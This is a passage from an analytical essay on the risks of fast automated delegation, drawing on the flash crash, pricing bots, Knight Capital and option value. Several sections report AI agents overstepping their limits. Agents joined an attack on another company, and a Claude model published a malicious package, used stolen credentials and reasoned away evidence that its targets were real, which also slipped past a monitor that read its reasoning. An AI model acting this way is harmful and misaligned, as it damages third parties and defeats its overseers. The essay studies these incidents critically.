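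The fast traders did not start the selling, but they made the fall worse. They were too small to absorb the selling. By 2:45 the fund manager had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, whereas the official report estimated that high-frequency traders had built up a net holding of only about 3,300. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* that these traders followed much the same pattern as on the days before, buying and then quickly selling again. This does little harm on a normal day, but on 6 May it meant that they competed with slower sellers for the few remaining buyers.

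Other researchers have questioned how much of the crash the official report explains. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), emphasised a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across markets. American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his contribution to the crash remains disputed.

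### What a five-second halt did

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Prices then stopped falling and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and we can't know what would have happened without it. But an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, though members warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

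The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising. Since the halt did not stop the seller, it seems to have helped by interrupting the fast traders' reactions to one another. It also put no one at a disadvantage, because every trader had to wait.

The halt covered only the futures market. Buyers for many individual shares disappeared at about the same time, and more than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share, went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares while its competitors carried on, and Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch made matters worse. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its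 price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Harm from programs interacting is harder to prevent than harm from one faulty program, because each program can pass its owner's tests. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule makes sense if the competitor's price is reasonable, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent in every round. At that rate a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds. These programs changed their prices about once a day, so either owner had weeks to notice, but if they had reacted every second, the price would have passed $20 million in less than a minute.

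AI agents can also influence one another in unplanned ways. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated for days, and about 700 had joined an attack on another company. Limiting what each agent may do gives little protection when hundreds act together.

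### Agents that explained the evidence away

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

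Anthropic was most concerned about the model Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated and kept treating new evidence as part of the simulation.

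Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real by showing its outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described what it was seeing as real after only about 1 per cent of its actions. Researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility more often, in 88 per cent of replays rather than about 11 per cent, but it was about as likely as before to go ahead. It abandoned its original route only when told outright in a message that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of replays.

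Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although in most replays it carried on. Anthropic called the failures biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that any model had pursued a goal other than its assigned task or tried to hide its actions.

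This was a change from July, when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The incidents certainly could not have happened without the setup error, and Anthropic still thinks properly isolated tests would have prevented all four. But a careful person in the same position would probably have stopped to ask, and no rival would have gained from the delay.

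Anthropic was very slow to discover the incidents. It found the first three in late July, though they dated as far back as April. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. Knight's staff could see the trouble within minutes because the firm was losing money so fast, but a quiet break-in can do harm for months.

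### Why a wrong aim is hard to contain

A faulty program usually repeats one kind of mistake. Knight's router could only place orders, so a limit on its positions would have capped the damage. But an agent that pursues the wrong aim, or the right aim by unacceptable means, looks for another way when it is blocked. Mythos 5 needed an e-mail address to publish its package, and a phone number to get the address. When it could not find a free number, it tried to get money to pay for one, and when that failed, it found an e-mail provider that did not require one.

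The same difference would matter at the headphone shop. A price floor of $80 protects an owner whose program can only set prices. If the owner instead tells an agent to sell as many headphones as possible, the agent might also promise free repairs, send customers misleading emails or order far too much stock. The price floor wouldn't prevent any of these. The owner could add a limit for each, but would have to think of the problem first.

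An agent competently pursuing the wrong aim is also harder to notice than a crashed computer or a million unexplained trades, because it appears to be making progress. Anthropic tested a new monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

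Switching the agent off may not end the harm either. Knight's losses stopped growing soon after it stopped trading and sold its unwanted shares, but a password stolen by an agent still works after the agent is switched off.

Limiting what an agent can reach is the most dependable safeguard, since an agent without an internet connection cannot attack anyone on the internet. But agents often need access to be useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions through a connection the testers had deliberately given it. Training may reduce the problem. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The lower rate is a clear improvement but still far too high for an agent that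 works unattended for a day.

### The value of waiting

A party that can act at once may still do better to wait if it cannot undo the action and useful information is coming. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land.

Suppose the headphone shop can order a batch of a new model for $100,000, with no right to return it. If the model gets good reviews, the shop will sell the batch for $160,000. If the reviews are bad, it will get only $60,000. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the reviews will appear in a month. Waiting for them would lose the shop $10,000 of early sales if they turn out to be good.

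| Choice | Gain if reviews are good | Gain if reviews are bad | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order now | $60,000 | −$40,000 | $10,000 |
| Wait, and order only after good reviews | $50,000 | 0 | $25,000 |

A delegate that orders whenever the expected profit is positive would order now. It would make money on average and still leave the shop $15,000 worse off than if it had waited. In general, if *p* is the chance of good news, *c* is what the delay costs when the news is good, and *L* is the loss from having acted when it is bad, waiting is better when

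(1 − p)L > pc

A rival makes waiting less attractive, but waiting can still be the better choice. Suppose there is an even chance that another shop will buy the only available batch during the month. Waiting still gains $12,500 on average, which is more than ordering now. Ordering now is better only if the chance of losing the batch is above 60 per cent. So premise 3, that rivals exploit whoever keeps the delay, can be true even when ordering now is the worse choice.

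Waiting is less useful when the action can be undone. If the shop could pay $5,000 to cancel its order after bad reviews, ordering now would gain $27,500 on average, and there would be no reason to wait. By contrast, nobody could cancel the Patriot shots that destroyed two allied aircraft.

Waiting has no such value if no new information will arrive, or if it wouldn't change the decision. Waiting also doesn't require a slow human, since an owner can instruct a program to hold certain orders until the reviews are out. But many approval steps have probably prevented losses just by taking time, even when the manager added nothing. A firm that removes such a step may unknowingly lose this benefit.

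### Whether careless firms lose

If fast mistakes are expensive, firms that delegate carelessly should lose to firms that delegate well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect market forces to be the main reason people keep control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

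Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence to operate in California and shut down. Uber's self-driving unit was known for lax safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety helped cause these failures. Tesla, also aggressive, faced lawsuits and investigations, and they leave its outcome open.

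Four companies are a small sample. A regulator also took away Cruise's licence, so the case shows what markets and regulators can do together. The harm was unusually visible too, because people know within hours whose car hit a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms do, and where TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely on them more.

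Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the argument from competition. They think that requiring a person to approve every action will usually turn into a rubber stamp or be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". But they regard this as an extreme form of control, and only one of many. Firms can also audit a system before using it, monitor it and step in when it behaves oddly, give it access only to what it needs, or install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically. Most of these add little delay. A limit on Knight's router would have been a circuit breaker, and a competitor with one would have traded just as fast.

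Managers also have personal reasons to be careful. Suppose an AI agent would add $1 million a year to a firm's profit but has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The firm would gain $750,000 a year on average. If the manager would get a $10,000 bonus for the extra profit but lose a job worth $400,000 after a disaster, the manager would lose $10,000 a year on average and has reason to refuse. Fear of blame can thus prevent even profitable delegation. Once most firms in an industry have delegated, the same fear can push managers to delegate too, because a manager who fails in the same way as everyone else is easier to forgive than one who fell behind alone.

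Knight's case suggests that accountability is a weak protection against faults nobody has looked for. American rules required its chief executive to certify the firm's controls every year, and he signed in March 2012, after eight senior employees had given similar assurances. Knight had checked that its existing controls worked but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months before the disaster, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but did not look for others like it. The SEC (2013) later fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what the fault had already cost.

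Knight paid for its own mistake but, as in the race for speed, a firm counts only the harm it bears itself. If a delegate adds $5 million to profit and causes an average of $8 million of harm, it does more harm than good. A firm that bears less than 62.5 per cent of that harm still gains by using it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that firms have often competed by neglecting safety. They list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples, and say that these races ended when regulation made the firms bear the costs. So the market discourages careless delegation only where someone can trace the harm and make the firm pay.

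Luck can also protect a careless firm for a long time. Knight's old code had been faulty since 2005, and seven years passed before anything activated it. A careless firm with a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through five years unharmed. If there were five such firms and their disasters were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be almost 99 per cent. A careful competitor should therefore expect to face a careless one that has been lucky. If all five used the same faulty software and failed together, the chance would drop back to 59 per cent.

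How much the lucky firm's run matters depends on what it can win in five years. If the firms sell headphones, a careful one that stays in business can take back its customers when the careless one finally fails. A careful AI laboratory may not get that chance if its rival has used the five years to build a lead that keeps growing, or if the rival's failure harms everyone else too.
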